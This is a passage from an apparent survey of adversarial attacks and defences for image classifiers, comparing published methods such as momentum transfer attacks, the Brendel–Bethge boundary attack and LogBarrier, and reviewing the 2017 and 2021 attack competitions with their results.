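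The Small-Query attack performs well with few queries even without that help. On ResNet-101, its mean distance after 1,000 queries was 8.9, compared with 18.4 for Prior-OPT from a random start, and Prior-OPT caught up only at about 2,000 queries. But the Small-Query attack works only for untargeted attacks under L2. The PGD start was also limited to untargeted attacks in these experiments, so a surrogate remains hardest to use in targeted attacks.

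### Guidance from an autoencoder

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent hard-label attack guided by a different kind of model, an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. The autoencoder has learned what photographs look like but does not classify them.

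The attack walks along the target's boundary in the space of codes. With $E$ for the encoder and $G$ for the decoder, it starts from the original's code $z_s = E(x)$ and tests images of the form

$$x' = x + G(z) - G(z_s).$$

Adding only the difference between two reconstructions preserves the original's fine detail because most of the reconstruction error cancels out. At each boundary point, the attack estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, as HopSkipJump does, but with random codes instead of random images. It then searches along a semicircle for a closer boundary point. The search is efficient because a code has far fewer numbers than an image.

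In an attack on one photograph, the code $z_s$ is fixed, so a search over differences between codes has at most $k$ dimensions. Khine and colleagues say that taking differences doubles the number of dimensions from $k$ to $2k$, but their theorem gives $2k$ only as an upper limit and lets both codes vary. The lower limit isn't a weakness of the method, because searching fewer dimensions takes fewer queries.

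They measure results partly by structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 5,000 queries, their attack averaged 0.996 and HopSkipJump 0.860. On a ViT, the closest rival, CGBA, a pixel-based search along semicircles, was much nearer, at 0.981 to 0.994. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked for attacks on networks that classify other kinds of pictures. A surrogate classifier would not transfer so easily to a task with different classes.

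That comparison was with Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and two versions of CGBA, none of which uses a surrogate. It therefore doesn't show whether an autoencoder is a better guide than a surrogate's gradient, or whether the two would work better together. The result is consistent with what Brunner and colleagues found on ImageNet in 2018, that knowledge about pictures helped several times as much as knowledge of another network's gradients. A direct test would add a surrogate's gradient to the search over codes and compare the versions with and without it at the same number of queries.

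Even this attack may need a classifier's gradients to get started. For a targeted attack, it encodes an adjusted photograph of the target class, but the resulting image sometimes no longer belongs to that class. When that happens, Khine and colleagues correct the code with up to 50 steps of gradient descent on a classification loss. A classifier that returns only labels doesn't provide this gradient, so a label-only attacker would have to get it from a surrogate.

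## Attack competitions without queries and with full access

Two other contests gave attackers different levels of access to the defences. In 2017 attackers received no output from the defences, which made a boundary walk impossible. The 2021 contest gave them the gradients, so they didn't need a surrogate. Together the contests look like a natural test of whether access determines which kind of attack wins.

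### The 2017 contest

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the earlier contest, which Google Brain ran for NIPS 2017. It had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs and gave the altered images to every defence. They drew an L∞ limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness steps out of 255 for each batch of 100 photographs, and clipped any image that exceeded it.

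An untargeted attack earned a point whenever a defence misclassified one of its images, and a targeted attack earned one whenever the defence gave the chosen class. A defence earned a point for each correct answer. The table gives the points as a share of the maximum.

| Track | First place | Second place | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 78.2% | 77.7% | 34.6% |
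| Targeted attack | 40.2% | 36.9% | 20.0% |
| Defence | 95.3% | 92.4% | 77.3% |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Judging by the raw points, each defence score averages over 145 attacks, many of them weak. This is how the best defence could score 95.3% while the best attack scored 78.2%. The 2018 challenge instead kept only the smallest perturbation that any of five strong attacks found.

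### The momentum attack

TSAIL's attack addresses a problem with transfer that Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured on undefended networks in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. A single fast-gradient step computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images. The iterated version fooled Inception v3 on every image but Inception v4 on only 22.8%. Dong and colleagues argue that one long step underfits the surrogate, while many greedy steps overfit it.

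Their remedy is to step along a running total of the gradients:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1}).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is the perturbation limit divided by the number of steps. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values keeps one large gradient from dominating the rest. In the contest the team set the decay factor $\mu$ to 1, so old gradients counted in full. If the gradients for one pixel value over four steps are 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 in arbitrary units, the plain iterated attack moves that value up, up, down and up. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, so the momentum attack moves it up all four times.

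Momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8% on Inception v4, but only from 4.1% to 7.8% on a network with ensemble adversarial training. An attack using a single undefended surrogate would therefore have done poorly in the contest. For the untargeted track, the team instead ran ten steps against a weighted average of the raw class scores of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained.

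Sangxia Huang finished half a point behind with an attack that averaged gradients over slightly distorted copies of the image. His attack's lowest success rate against any defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for TSAIL's. An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use might reasonably prefer Huang's.

The targeted result is harder to explain. The third-placed team, FatFingers, found that targeted attacks computed on one network almost never produced the chosen class on another. TSAIL also saw no targeted transfer in its tests, so it attacked several widely used public networks, and its attacks produced the chosen class 40.2% of the time. Many defences probably contained those networks. For example, the second-placed defence was the organisers' baseline network with extra layers in front, and TSAIL gave that network two thirds of the weight at the smallest perturbation limit. Attackers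 could not query the defences, but they often had most of a defence's parameters on their own machines.

### Denoising and randomising defences

TSAIL's defence passes each image through a denoising network that tries to subtract the perturbation. The team trained this denoiser to make the classifier's top-layer features match those of the clean image, which worked better than training it to restore the pixels. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the training images came from 14 kinds of attack, and the entry averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.

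The second-placed team's defence enlarged each image to a random size, padded it with zeros at a random position, and averaged the baseline network's predictions over 30 such versions. This raised the network's score from 77.3% to 92.4%. The designers reported that attackers who knew about the random layers still couldn't break the defence completely. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (2020) lists the method among the defences that Athalye and colleagues re-examined, most of which relied on masking.

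Yerkebulan Berdibekov came fourth with a much simpler defense, a 2 by 2 median filter in front of four adversarially trained networks. He also published tests that suggest why filters did so well. An attack computed on the four networks fooled their averaged output on every image without the filter and on 39% with it. An attack computed on seven normally trained networks fooled the same average on 29% of images without the filter and on 35% with it. The filter therefore didn't help against attacks transferred from different networks, but it weakened attacks computed on copies of the same networks without the filter, which were common in this contest.

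The average score also didn't show how badly a defence could fail. TSAIL's defence classified only 11.8% of images correctly against the strongest attack it faced. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, for an entry that ranked 24th. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that practical systems may reach a reasonable level of robustness when attackers have no access. The average scores support that conclusion only if attackers are no better than the typical entrant of 2017.

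### Transfer attacks since 2017

They are now far better. Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which mostly used one normally trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, included the TSAIL denoiser among its targets. The table gives the percentage of images each target misclassified. DiffPure, a more recent defence, cleans the image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

| Attack | Vision transformer (ViT) | 2017 denoiser | DiffPure | Adversarially trained network |
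|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated fast gradient | 7.5 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 39.7 |
| Momentum (2017 winner) | 14.5 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 40.6 |
| MEF | 68.4 | 86.7 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 90.6 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 60.9 |

MEF searches for perturbed images whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss, on the theory that these regions overlap more between networks. OPS computes its gradients on transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. With OPS, an attacker with one ordinary ResNet-50 can defeat the 2017 winner almost every time without querying it.

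The adversarially trained network resists attack much better. Even the weakest attacks in the comparison succeed against it about 40% of the time, but most of that is probably ordinary error on unaltered photographs, and OPS adds only about 21 points. The surrogate was trained normally, which Awad and colleagues' results showed is a poor match for such a target, so a better-informed attacker would likely succeed more often. All the figures depend on a perturbation limit of 16/255, four times the 2021 contest's limit for ImageNet.

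Progress has been less steady than the literature suggests. Wang and colleagues found that several newer gradient-based attacks do worse than VMI-FGSM, which smooths the gradient over nearby points. Their averages include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. Without the surrogate, VMI-FGSM has an average success rate of 48.8% over the other twelve targets. The later AdaMSI-FGM averages 34.9%, and AI-FGTM averages 31.0%, less than the 33.1% of the 2017 momentum attack.

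They attribute this to unfair comparisons, in which a new attack is compared only with weak or unrelated predecessors. For instance, attacks that transform the input usually beat those that only adjust the gradient, so a new transformation attack looks impressive if its designers compare it only with gradient-adjusting attacks. The benchmark fixes this by giving every untargeted attack the same surrogate, limit and ten steps. The work per step still varies, because methods that average over many copies of an image compute many more gradients. The ranking therefore doesn't measure efficiency, though that matters little to an attacker with time to spare.

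### The 2021 contest

*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a contest run by Tsinghua University and Alibaba that gave attacks full access to gradients. More than 1,600 teams entered. The first stage used 15 published defences, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. The later stages used 15 others, which the organisers kept secret so that nobody could tune an attack to them. The perturbation limits were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, again under L∞.

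The organisers admitted only adversarially trained models, partly because their outputs are deterministic and their gradients are computable. This probably excluded many of the models with masked gradients, on which a boundary walk has its clearest advantage.

The score was the misclassification rate averaged over the 15 models. It included images that a model got wrong without any attack, so an entry that returned every photograph unchanged would have scored well above zero. Attacks could use up to an average of 100 gradient computations and 200 forward passes per image, so they could use fewer on some images and more on others.

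The organisers' report gives no official baseline scores, but the fourth-placed team, BorderLine, published its first-stage results as it built up its attack.

| Attack | First-stage score |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 |
| PGD with diversified starting points | 51.76 |
| The same, with a new target class at each restart | 52.09 |
| The same, with momentum | 52.23 |
| The same, with starting points based on real images | 52.40 |
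| Winning team's entry | 52.53 |

The starting points account for 5.58 points of the 6.35-point gap between plain PGD and the winner. Momentum had more than doubled transfer between two undefended networks in 2017, but it added only 0.14 points here, where the attack uses the target's own gradients and has no surrogate to overfit.

### What the leading entries changed

Ordinary PGD restarts from points that differ only in random pixel noise, and the network may give much the same output at all of them. Several of the top teams used a published variant that diversifies the starting points. It draws a random weight for each class and takes a few steps that change the weighted sum of the class scores as much as possible, then runs normal PGD. The runs therefore start at points where the network's outputs differ.

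The winning team found that some weights work better than others. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. It records the weights that succeeded in the first round and favours the same signs afterwards. The choice of signs barely mattered on seven of eleven defences, where even deliberately reversing them raised robust accuracy by only about half a point. On one of the others, robust accuracy was 24.8% with reversed signs, 10.0% with random weights and 7.8% with the favoured signs. On some defences, the best start first raises the score of the true class, which Liu and colleagues suspect is a sign of gradient masking.

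This may also explain why starting points improved the results so much in BorderLine's table. In Liu and colleagues' tests, diversified starts lowered robust accuracy by less than two points on most defences but by 12 to 33 points on four. A large average gain can therefore come from a few models with misleading gradients.

The second-placed team, UM-SIAT, changed the loss because the standard one saturated on many of the defences and its gradient became too small to use, much as in the earlier distillation example. The team divided all the raw scores by the true class's lead over the runner-up before computing the loss. This reduces a lead of 500 points to 1, so in a two-class problem the wrong class gets a probability of 27% instead of practically zero.

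Most of the leading teams also reallocated steps between images. S3L, which came third, estimated that about half of the images were easy to attack, 40% were nearly impossible, and the remaining 10% accounted for the differences between teams. It began with five steps at twice the permitted perturbation and dropped any image on which these failed. By its own count, this wrongly discarded only about one image in 10,000. If nine images in ten take 10 gradient computations each before the attack succeeds or is abandoned, an average limit of 100 per image leaves 910 for each of the rest. The winners also dropped the hardest images, which they identified by a low loss.

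In the final, the top six scores ranged from 50.887 to 51.104. If the organisers tested every model on 10,000 images, as they report, the winner's lead of 0.143 points amounts to about 215 successes out of 150,000, and second place beat third by nine successes. Liu and colleagues mention only 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which would make the gaps even less certain. The six entries were practically equal, and all of them improved greatly on plain PGD.

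### Whether access decides the winner

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker saw | Nothing | Labels, for 1,000 queries per image | Class scores and gradients |
| What counted | Errors within an L∞ limit of 4 to 16/255 | Median L2 distance | Errors within an L∞ limit of 4 or 8/255 |
| Images | Full-size photographs | 64 by 64 photographs | Mostly CIFAR-10 |
| Untargeted winner | Transfer attack | Combined attack | Improved PGD |

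The winning attacks change with the level of access, but in 2017 this was nearly inevitable because the rules excluded boundary walks. Of the three competitions, only the 2018 challenge made both a surrogate model and a boundary walk useful, and a pure transfer attack still won its targeted track.

The competition scores also don't show how much access helps an attacker. In 2017, attackers with no access to the defences caused errors on 78% of images, while in 2021 attackers with full gradients caused errors on 51%. Less access can't make an attack stronger, but the 2017 attackers were allowed larger perturbations and faced many weak defences, whereas the 2021 defences all used adversarial training.

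Differences between entrants are another confounder, though Yinpeng Dong took part in all three events. He was on the team that won in 2017 with a transfer attack, took second place in 2018 with a boundary walk that started from an image made with a surrogate model, and helped to organise the 2021 contest. His switch to a boundary walk once queries were available fits the idea that access matters. But the 2018 rules also rewarded small L2 distances for the first time, and a boundary walk is a natural way to shorten a perturbation.

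The scoring rule may matter even more in the 2021 result. With full access, an attacker can use the model's gradients to follow the decision boundary, but none of the top six teams describes doing so. Under a fixed limit on perturbation size, a perturbation of 3/255 scored no higher than one of 8/255, so any steps used to shrink a successful perturbation were unavailable for other images.

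## Following the boundary with the model's own gradients

Two years before the 2021 contest, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) introduced an attack that uses gradients to follow the boundary, in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. Like their earlier Boundary Attack, it starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the boundary towards the original. Instead of taking random steps, it uses full access to the model to find which way the boundary faces with one gradient computation, then calculates the best step from that. Foolbox lists it as the Brendel & Bethge attack, after the paper's first and last authors.

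### Finding the boundary and its direction

The starting image can be random noise, a real picture from another class or the output of another attack. In their tests, Brendel and colleagues used the nearest sample (in L2 distance) that the model put in a different class, or in the target class for a targeted attack. A binary search between this image and the original then finds a point close to the boundary in at most ten steps, and ten steps are enough to reduce a gap of 9 to less than 0.01.

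To find which way the boundary faces, the attack uses the true class's lead over its strongest rival. With $m_t$ for the logarithm of the probability the model gives to class $t$, and $y$ for the true class, the lead at an image $\tilde x$ is

$$a(\tilde x) = m_y(\tilde x) - \max_{t \neq y} m_t(\tilde x).$$

The lead is positive where the model is right, negative where it is wrong and zero on the boundary. Its gradient, $b = \nabla a(\tilde x)$, is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the boundary's direction.

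Turning raw scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every class, so $a$ is also the difference between two raw scores. Defences like distillation flatten the usual loss but not this difference, so they don't mask the gradients this attack uses. Brendel and colleagues point out that the Carlini & Wagner attack uses the same difference, so the protection against masking comes from the difference in raw scores rather than from walking along the boundary.

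### The optimisation problem

At each point $\tilde x$, the attack looks for the step $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta \|x - \tilde x - \delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad 0 \le \tilde x + \delta \le 1, \quad b^\top \delta = c, \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le r.$$

The expression on the left is the distance between the new image and the original $x$, in the attacker's chosen measure. The first constraint keeps every pixel value in its legal range. The second puts the new image on the boundary, treating the boundary as flat. Here $c = -a(\tilde x)$ is the change needed to bring the lead to zero. The last constraint limits the length of the step, since the boundary is only roughly flat and only near $\tilde x$. The region it allows is called the trust region, and $r$ is the attack's main setting.

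General-purpose solvers were too slow and numerically unstable for problems with this many pixel values, so Brendel and colleagues wrote their own solver. For L2, the solver ignores the pixel limits, solves the remaining problem exactly, moves any out-of-range values back into range, and repeats. For L∞, it fixes a maximum change per value, solves the corresponding L2 problem, and uses binary search to find the smallest maximum that works.

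### One step by hand

In the two-pixel example used earlier, the original is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the line $x + 2y = 5$. The binary search has brought the attack to (5, 0), which is 5 away from the original. Steps can be at most 2 long, so $r = 4$. The example ignores the pixel limits.

If the lead is $a = 5 - x - 2y$, its gradient is $(-1, -2)$ everywhere and its value at (5, 0) is zero. The step must therefore satisfy $-\delta_1 - 2\delta_2 = 0$, which leaves only moves along the line. The move of length 2 that heads towards the original is (−1.79, 0.89). It takes the attack to about (3.21, 0.89) and reduces the distance from 5 to 3.33. Another full step reduces it to 2.29, and a third step of 0.47 reaches (1, 2), the nearest point on the line, at a distance of 2.24.

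Even with 12,288 pixel values, one gradient computation gives the boundary's direction, whereas a walk that uses only labels would need thousands of queries to estimate it well.

The attack ends at a different image if the attacker measures distance differently. Brendel and colleagues also used the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, and the L0 distance, which counts how many values changed.

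| Distance | Nearest point on the line | Distance there |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| L∞ | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| L1 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| L0 | (0, 2.5) or (5, 0) | 1 |

The L0 row shows a possible problem. The starting point (5, 0) is already as good as any other under L0, although it is twice as far away as (0, 2.5) under L1.

### Staying close to a curved boundary

Real boundaries curve, so each step lands slightly off the boundary. If the boundary curves like a circle of radius 10, a step of length 2 misses it by about 0.2, and a step of length 1 by about 0.05. Halving the step cuts the error to a quarter, so the trust region helps by keeping steps short. The next step corrects the remaining error.

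That correction depends on the sign of $c$, which is wrong in the published equation. Suppose a step has landed at a point where $x + 2y = 6$, so that $a = -1$. With $c = a$, as published, the next step would move to $x + 2y = 7$, further from the boundary. The first author's code, *BrendelBethge attacks* (wielandbrendel, 2019), uses $c = -a$, which brings the point back to the boundary at $x + 2y = 5$. If the experiments used the same sign as the code, the error doesn't affect the results.

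The code also targets a point slightly beyond the boundary, so that the image stays misclassified. If the boundary is at 5, the target is 5.1, whether the starting point is 4 or 6. The code also smooths its estimate of the boundary's direction over several steps, giving the newest gradient a weight of 20%. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to remove noise from the estimate, so the gradients at the boundary were evidently somewhat noisy.

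### Six models and four distances

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with established attacks on six models. They tried between one and 96 settings for each attack, repeated each run five times and kept the best result for each image. The table shows the untargeted L2 and L∞ results on 1,000 images per model, and lower is better in every column. "PGD with Adam" replaces PGD's plain step with a widely used adaptive one.

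| Model | Median L2: Carlini & Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge | Accuracy under L∞ attack: PGD | PGD with Adam | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 | 76.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| MNIST, distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 32.1% | 31.3% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
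| 64 by 64 ImageNet, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 53.3% | 53.5% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 37.0% |

On the adversarially trained MNIST model, the attack's median perturbation was 28% smaller than DDN's and about a third the size of Carlini & Wagner's. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the three L2 attacks performed almost equally, and the L∞ attacks' results differed by one image in a thousand. A tester who had used only DDN and PGD would have reached nearly the same estimate of the CIFAR-10 model's robustness but would have overestimated the MNIST model's.

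The accuracies are comparable only within a row, because Brendel and colleagues chose a separate L∞ limit for each model so that the best attack would leave accuracy at around 50%. The limit was 0.0006 for the ResNet-50 and 0.0015, or about 0.4 of one step on the 255-step brightness scale, for logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training that others had already broken. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file removes perturbations this small, so these two rows show how well the attacks optimise but are weak evidence of practical danger.

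An earlier version of the paper gives quite different accuracies for logit pairing at the same stated limit, 24.1% under PGD and 19.3% under the new attack. The main text doesn't explain the change. In both versions, accuracy was about a fifth lower under the new attack than under PGD, so this relative difference seems more reliable than the accuracy figures themselves.

In targeted attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST model, Brendel and colleagues' attack had a median L2 distance of 1.70, compared with 2.22 for DDN and 4.79 for Carlini & Wagner. PGD with Adam did better in one comparison, the targeted L∞ attack on logit pairing, where it reduced accuracy to 0.6% and their attack reduced it to 0.9%. Their attack had its largest leads in L1 and L0, which they tested on every model except the ResNet-50. On the adversarially trained MNIST model, EAD, a relative of Carlini & Wagner designed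 for L1, produced L1 perturbations about five times as large as theirs. The competing L0 attacks were even weaker and often failed completely on defended models.

### How the results held up

Two years later, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) compared the attack with a new one, FMN, which extends DDN's approach to all four distances. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks. The first number in each cell is for settings chosen separately for each image, and the second is for the same settings across the whole data set. The middle model is trained with interval bound propagation, a method for making robustness provable.

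| Attack | MNIST, adversarially trained | MNIST, interval bound propagation | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini & Wagner | 4.22 / 5.15 | No result | 0.67 / 0.86 |
| DDN | 1.71 / 2.01 | 0.79 / 1.15 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 1.34 / 1.82 | 1.61 / 4.57 | 0.63 / 0.86 |
| FMN | 1.23 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 1.56 | 0.61 / 0.67 |

The three older attacks rank the same on the adversarially trained models as they did in 2019, at least with careful tuning. On the interval-bound model, the Brendel–Bethge attack's perturbations were twice as large as DDN's. The attack may have been following a part of the boundary that doesn't lead to the nearest point. But under L∞ it did slightly better than FMN on that model, at 0.402 against 0.404, so bad gradients alone don't explain the problem.

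The second numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2019 claim that the attack needs virtually no tuning. Brendel and colleagues found that changing the best trust region a hundredfold in either direction made the results less than 15% worse, while a tenfold change made Carlini & Wagner's almost 50% worse. But with one choice for all images, the attack's median rose by 37% on the CIFAR-10 model and DDN's by only 3%. Some of the increase may come from having fewer starting points to choose from rather than from the trust region. Even in the 2019 tests, using one setting and a single run instead of five made the results 15% to 19% worse.

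The results also appear to depend on the starting image. For L1 on the adversarially trained MNIST model, the 2019 figures imply a median distance of about 2.96, if they are averages over the 784 pixels. Pintor and colleagues measured 5.81 for the same attack and 2.95 for FMN. They started from a random sample of another class rather than the nearest one, which could explain much of FMN's apparent lead on this model. For L0, the 2019 attack did better in the later test, altering 8 pixels compared with about 56 in 2019. Its original L0 result was therefore far from the minimum, even though it had easily beaten rival attacks.

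The claim of speed held up better. Brendel and colleagues reported that the L2 attack gets close to its final result in about 10 to 20 queries, where one query gives both the model's output and its gradient. In the later test, the attack took 22 queries to come within 10% of its final distance on the CIFAR-10 model and 24 on the adversarially trained MNIST model, where DDN took 136 and Carlini & Wagner took 799. The L2 attack took 337 queries on the interval-bound model.

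However, each query can take longer than in other attacks. According to the 2019 paper, solving for the step has little effect on running time. Pintor and colleagues found this roughly true for untargeted L2 attacks on the CIFAR-10 model, where the attack took 27 milliseconds per query, compared with 24 for DDN. But for L∞ it took 61 milliseconds, compared with 25 for FMN.

Testers don't always use this attack now. For example, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses FMN and two other gradient attacks, but not this one.

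### What the reviewers questioned

NeurIPS published the reviews of *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019). One reviewer saw major contributions in both the algorithm and the experiments. Another liked the idea of following the boundary but warned that other attacks could quickly overtake this one, and they more or less did.

The third reviewer considered the paper a straightforward extension of the Boundary Attack, not novel enough for the conference, and wasn't sure that adding gradients had improved the attack's performance. The reviewer also found the paper hard to follow because it didn't clearly separate white-box from black-box attacks, which made its claims about query efficiency difficult to judge, and because it used the symbol $c$ in its main equation long before explaining it.

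The team replied that the Boundary Attack takes random steps and never estimates the boundary's direction. They said the new attack solves an optimisation problem at each step, which required them to develop special algorithms. They also said the old attack often needs 100,000 queries to find reasonably small perturbations, while the new one usually needs 10 to 1,000. The reviewer accepted this and raised the score to 6. NeurIPS accepted the paper and asked for the L0 and L1 attacks and the comparison with Adam, which the first version lacked.

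The reply on novelty seems right. Both attacks follow the decision boundary, but nearly all of the new one's speed comes from how it calculates each step. The complaint about comparing query counts was also fair. A query that returns a gradient gives the attacker much more information than one that returns only a label, so the drop from 100,000 queries to 1,000 isn't due to a better search alone.

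### Are gradients more reliable near the boundary?

The third reviewer also asked for a geometric explanation of the claim that the attack resists gradient masking. Brendel and colleagues argue in the paper that most gradient attacks start near the original image, where a masked model may be flat, while theirs stays near the boundary, where gradients are most likely to be reliable. In their reply they added that the model's output has to change somewhere, so if it is flat around the original image, it must be steeper than usual where it changes.

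Suppose the true class's lead falls from 10 to −10 along a path of length 20, an average slope of 1. If the lead stays at 10 for the first nine units and at −10 for the last nine, it must fall by 20 over the middle two, a slope of 10. An attack that starts at the boundary then has a strong gradient to follow, whereas one that starts at the original image has none.

This is a good argument for masking of that shape, but it proves only that the surface is steep somewhere along the path. For example, the lead could drop sharply from 10 to 0.001, fall slowly through zero, and then drop sharply again, which would put the boundary on the flat stretch.

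A steep gradient can also point in a misleading direction. For example, the boundary $y = 0.01 \sin(1000x)$ is flat overall but has ripples 0.01 high. Their sides have a slope of up to 10, so the gradient can point 84° away from the useful direction for a longer step. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence had a spiky loss surface, and this attack could work poorly against it if its boundary is similarly rough. Smoothing the gradient over several steps should help if the errors mostly cancel out.

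The attack fails if the model has no useful gradient near the boundary. A defence that rounds every pixel to a few brightness levels has this effect, because a very small change to the image usually doesn't change the rounded version. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and the published code stops when the gradient gets that small. The attacker would have to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, whereas the original Boundary Attack could still run, since it needs only labels. A model that adds random noise to its input causes a different problem because the boundary moves between queries.

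The experiments don't show how much the boundary's gradients contribute. Distillation is the standard example of gradient masking, but all three L2 attacks did equally well against it. The attack's biggest L∞ gain over PGD, 14 points, came on the undefended ResNet-50, where one wouldn't expect masking. The attacks differ in their loss functions, their step rules and where they compute gradients, and any of these differences could explain that gain. The results on the adversarially trained MNIST model fit the claim better. Pintor and colleagues suspect that this model and the interval-bound one have noisy gradients and flat regions around clean images. The Brendel–Bethge attack had the best L∞ result on both models.

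A more direct test would compute gradients at several distances from the boundary and check how well each predicts where the nearby boundary lies. This would measure the quality of the gradients separately from the rest of the attack.

### The LogBarrier attack

Earlier the same year, Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack*, had also combined gradients with a start on the wrong side of the boundary. Their attack adds growing amounts of random noise to the original until the model misclassifies it, then moves back towards the original while a penalty keeps it from crossing the boundary. With $f_c$ for the model's output for the correct class and $f_{\max}$ for its highest output, the attack minimises

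$$\|\delta\|_2^2 - \lambda \log\big(f_{\max}(x+\delta) - f_c(x+\delta)\big).$$

The second term is small when the wrong class has a large lead, and it grows without limit as that lead shrinks to zero. The attack takes gradient steps to reduce the total. If a step makes the model's answer correct, the attack halves the step until the answer is wrong again. It then lowers $\lambda$ by a quarter and repeats, which lets the image settle closer to the boundary each time.

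If the boundary is the line $x + 2y = 5$ and the outputs differ by $x + 2y - 5$, the total is lowest at a distance of 2.44 from the original when $\lambda$ is 1, 2.26 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 2.24 when $\lambda$ is 0.01. The Brendel–Bethge attack follows the boundary, while LogBarrier approaches it from the far side. LogBarrier is simpler because each step is ordinary gradient descent, but it has more settings to choose.

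Finlay and colleagues compared it with the iterated fast gradient method under L∞. They masked gradients by rescaling the model's scores, much as distillation does, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified, so higher is better for the attacker.

| Network | LogBarrier | Iterated fast gradient |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended (limit 0.3) | 94.8 | 62.5 |
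| MNIST, masked | 99.8 | 32.9 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 95.4 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended (limit 8/255) | 98.7 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10, masked | 54.4 | 43.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 48.1 | 54.9 |

Finlay and colleagues' claim that the attack easily overcomes masking holds on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where its success fell from 98.7% to 54.4% although the boundary hadn't moved. Starting on the far side of the boundary clearly isn't enough by itself. Success probably fell because the penalty uses the model's probabilities. When these are nearly all 0 or 1, the penalty is flat except in a very thin band beside the boundary, and a step can easily jump across the band. Using raw scores, as the Brendel–Bethge attack in effect does, should avoid this.

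The iterated gradient attack used for comparison was also rather weak. Finlay and colleagues left the attacks they compared with LogBarrier at Foolbox's default settings, apart from capping the Boundary Attack's iterations. The iterated gradient attack was probably badly tuned, since it fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network only 75.8% of the time at a limit of 8/255. It still beat LogBarrier on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at that limit. LogBarrier did better on the most difficult images for that network, fooling it on 90% of all images at a distance of 0.096, compared with 0.138 for the gradient attack.

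Finlay and colleagues' attack fooled their own adversarially trained MNIST network on 95.4% of images at the usual limit of 0.3, which led them to question whether adversarial training does much on MNIST. That result probably reflects how they trained the network, because Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network still classified about 88% of images correctly at 0.3 in the best outside test that the Brendel–Bethge paper cites.

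The most informative comparison may be with the original Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients and which Finlay and colleagues limited to 5,000 iterations. On a CIFAR-10 network, its mean L2 distance was 0.111, slightly better than LogBarrier's 0.121. On full-size ImageNet photographs, its mean distance was 1.55, compared with 0.38 for LogBarrier. Gradients seem to matter much more when the image has many pixels.

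## AttackBench and the comparison of attacks under one budget

Most comparisons between attacks come from people who have just designed one of them, and these comparisons differ in their models, settings and amount of computing. AttackBench, a benchmark that Cinà and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2025, runs gradient-based attacks on the same models with the same budget. DDN shares first place for L2 on CIFAR-10. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which had beaten DDN in its designers' tests in 2019, comes second to last for L2 and last for L∞. This reversal seems to come mostly from how the software chose the attack's starting images.

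### The test conditions

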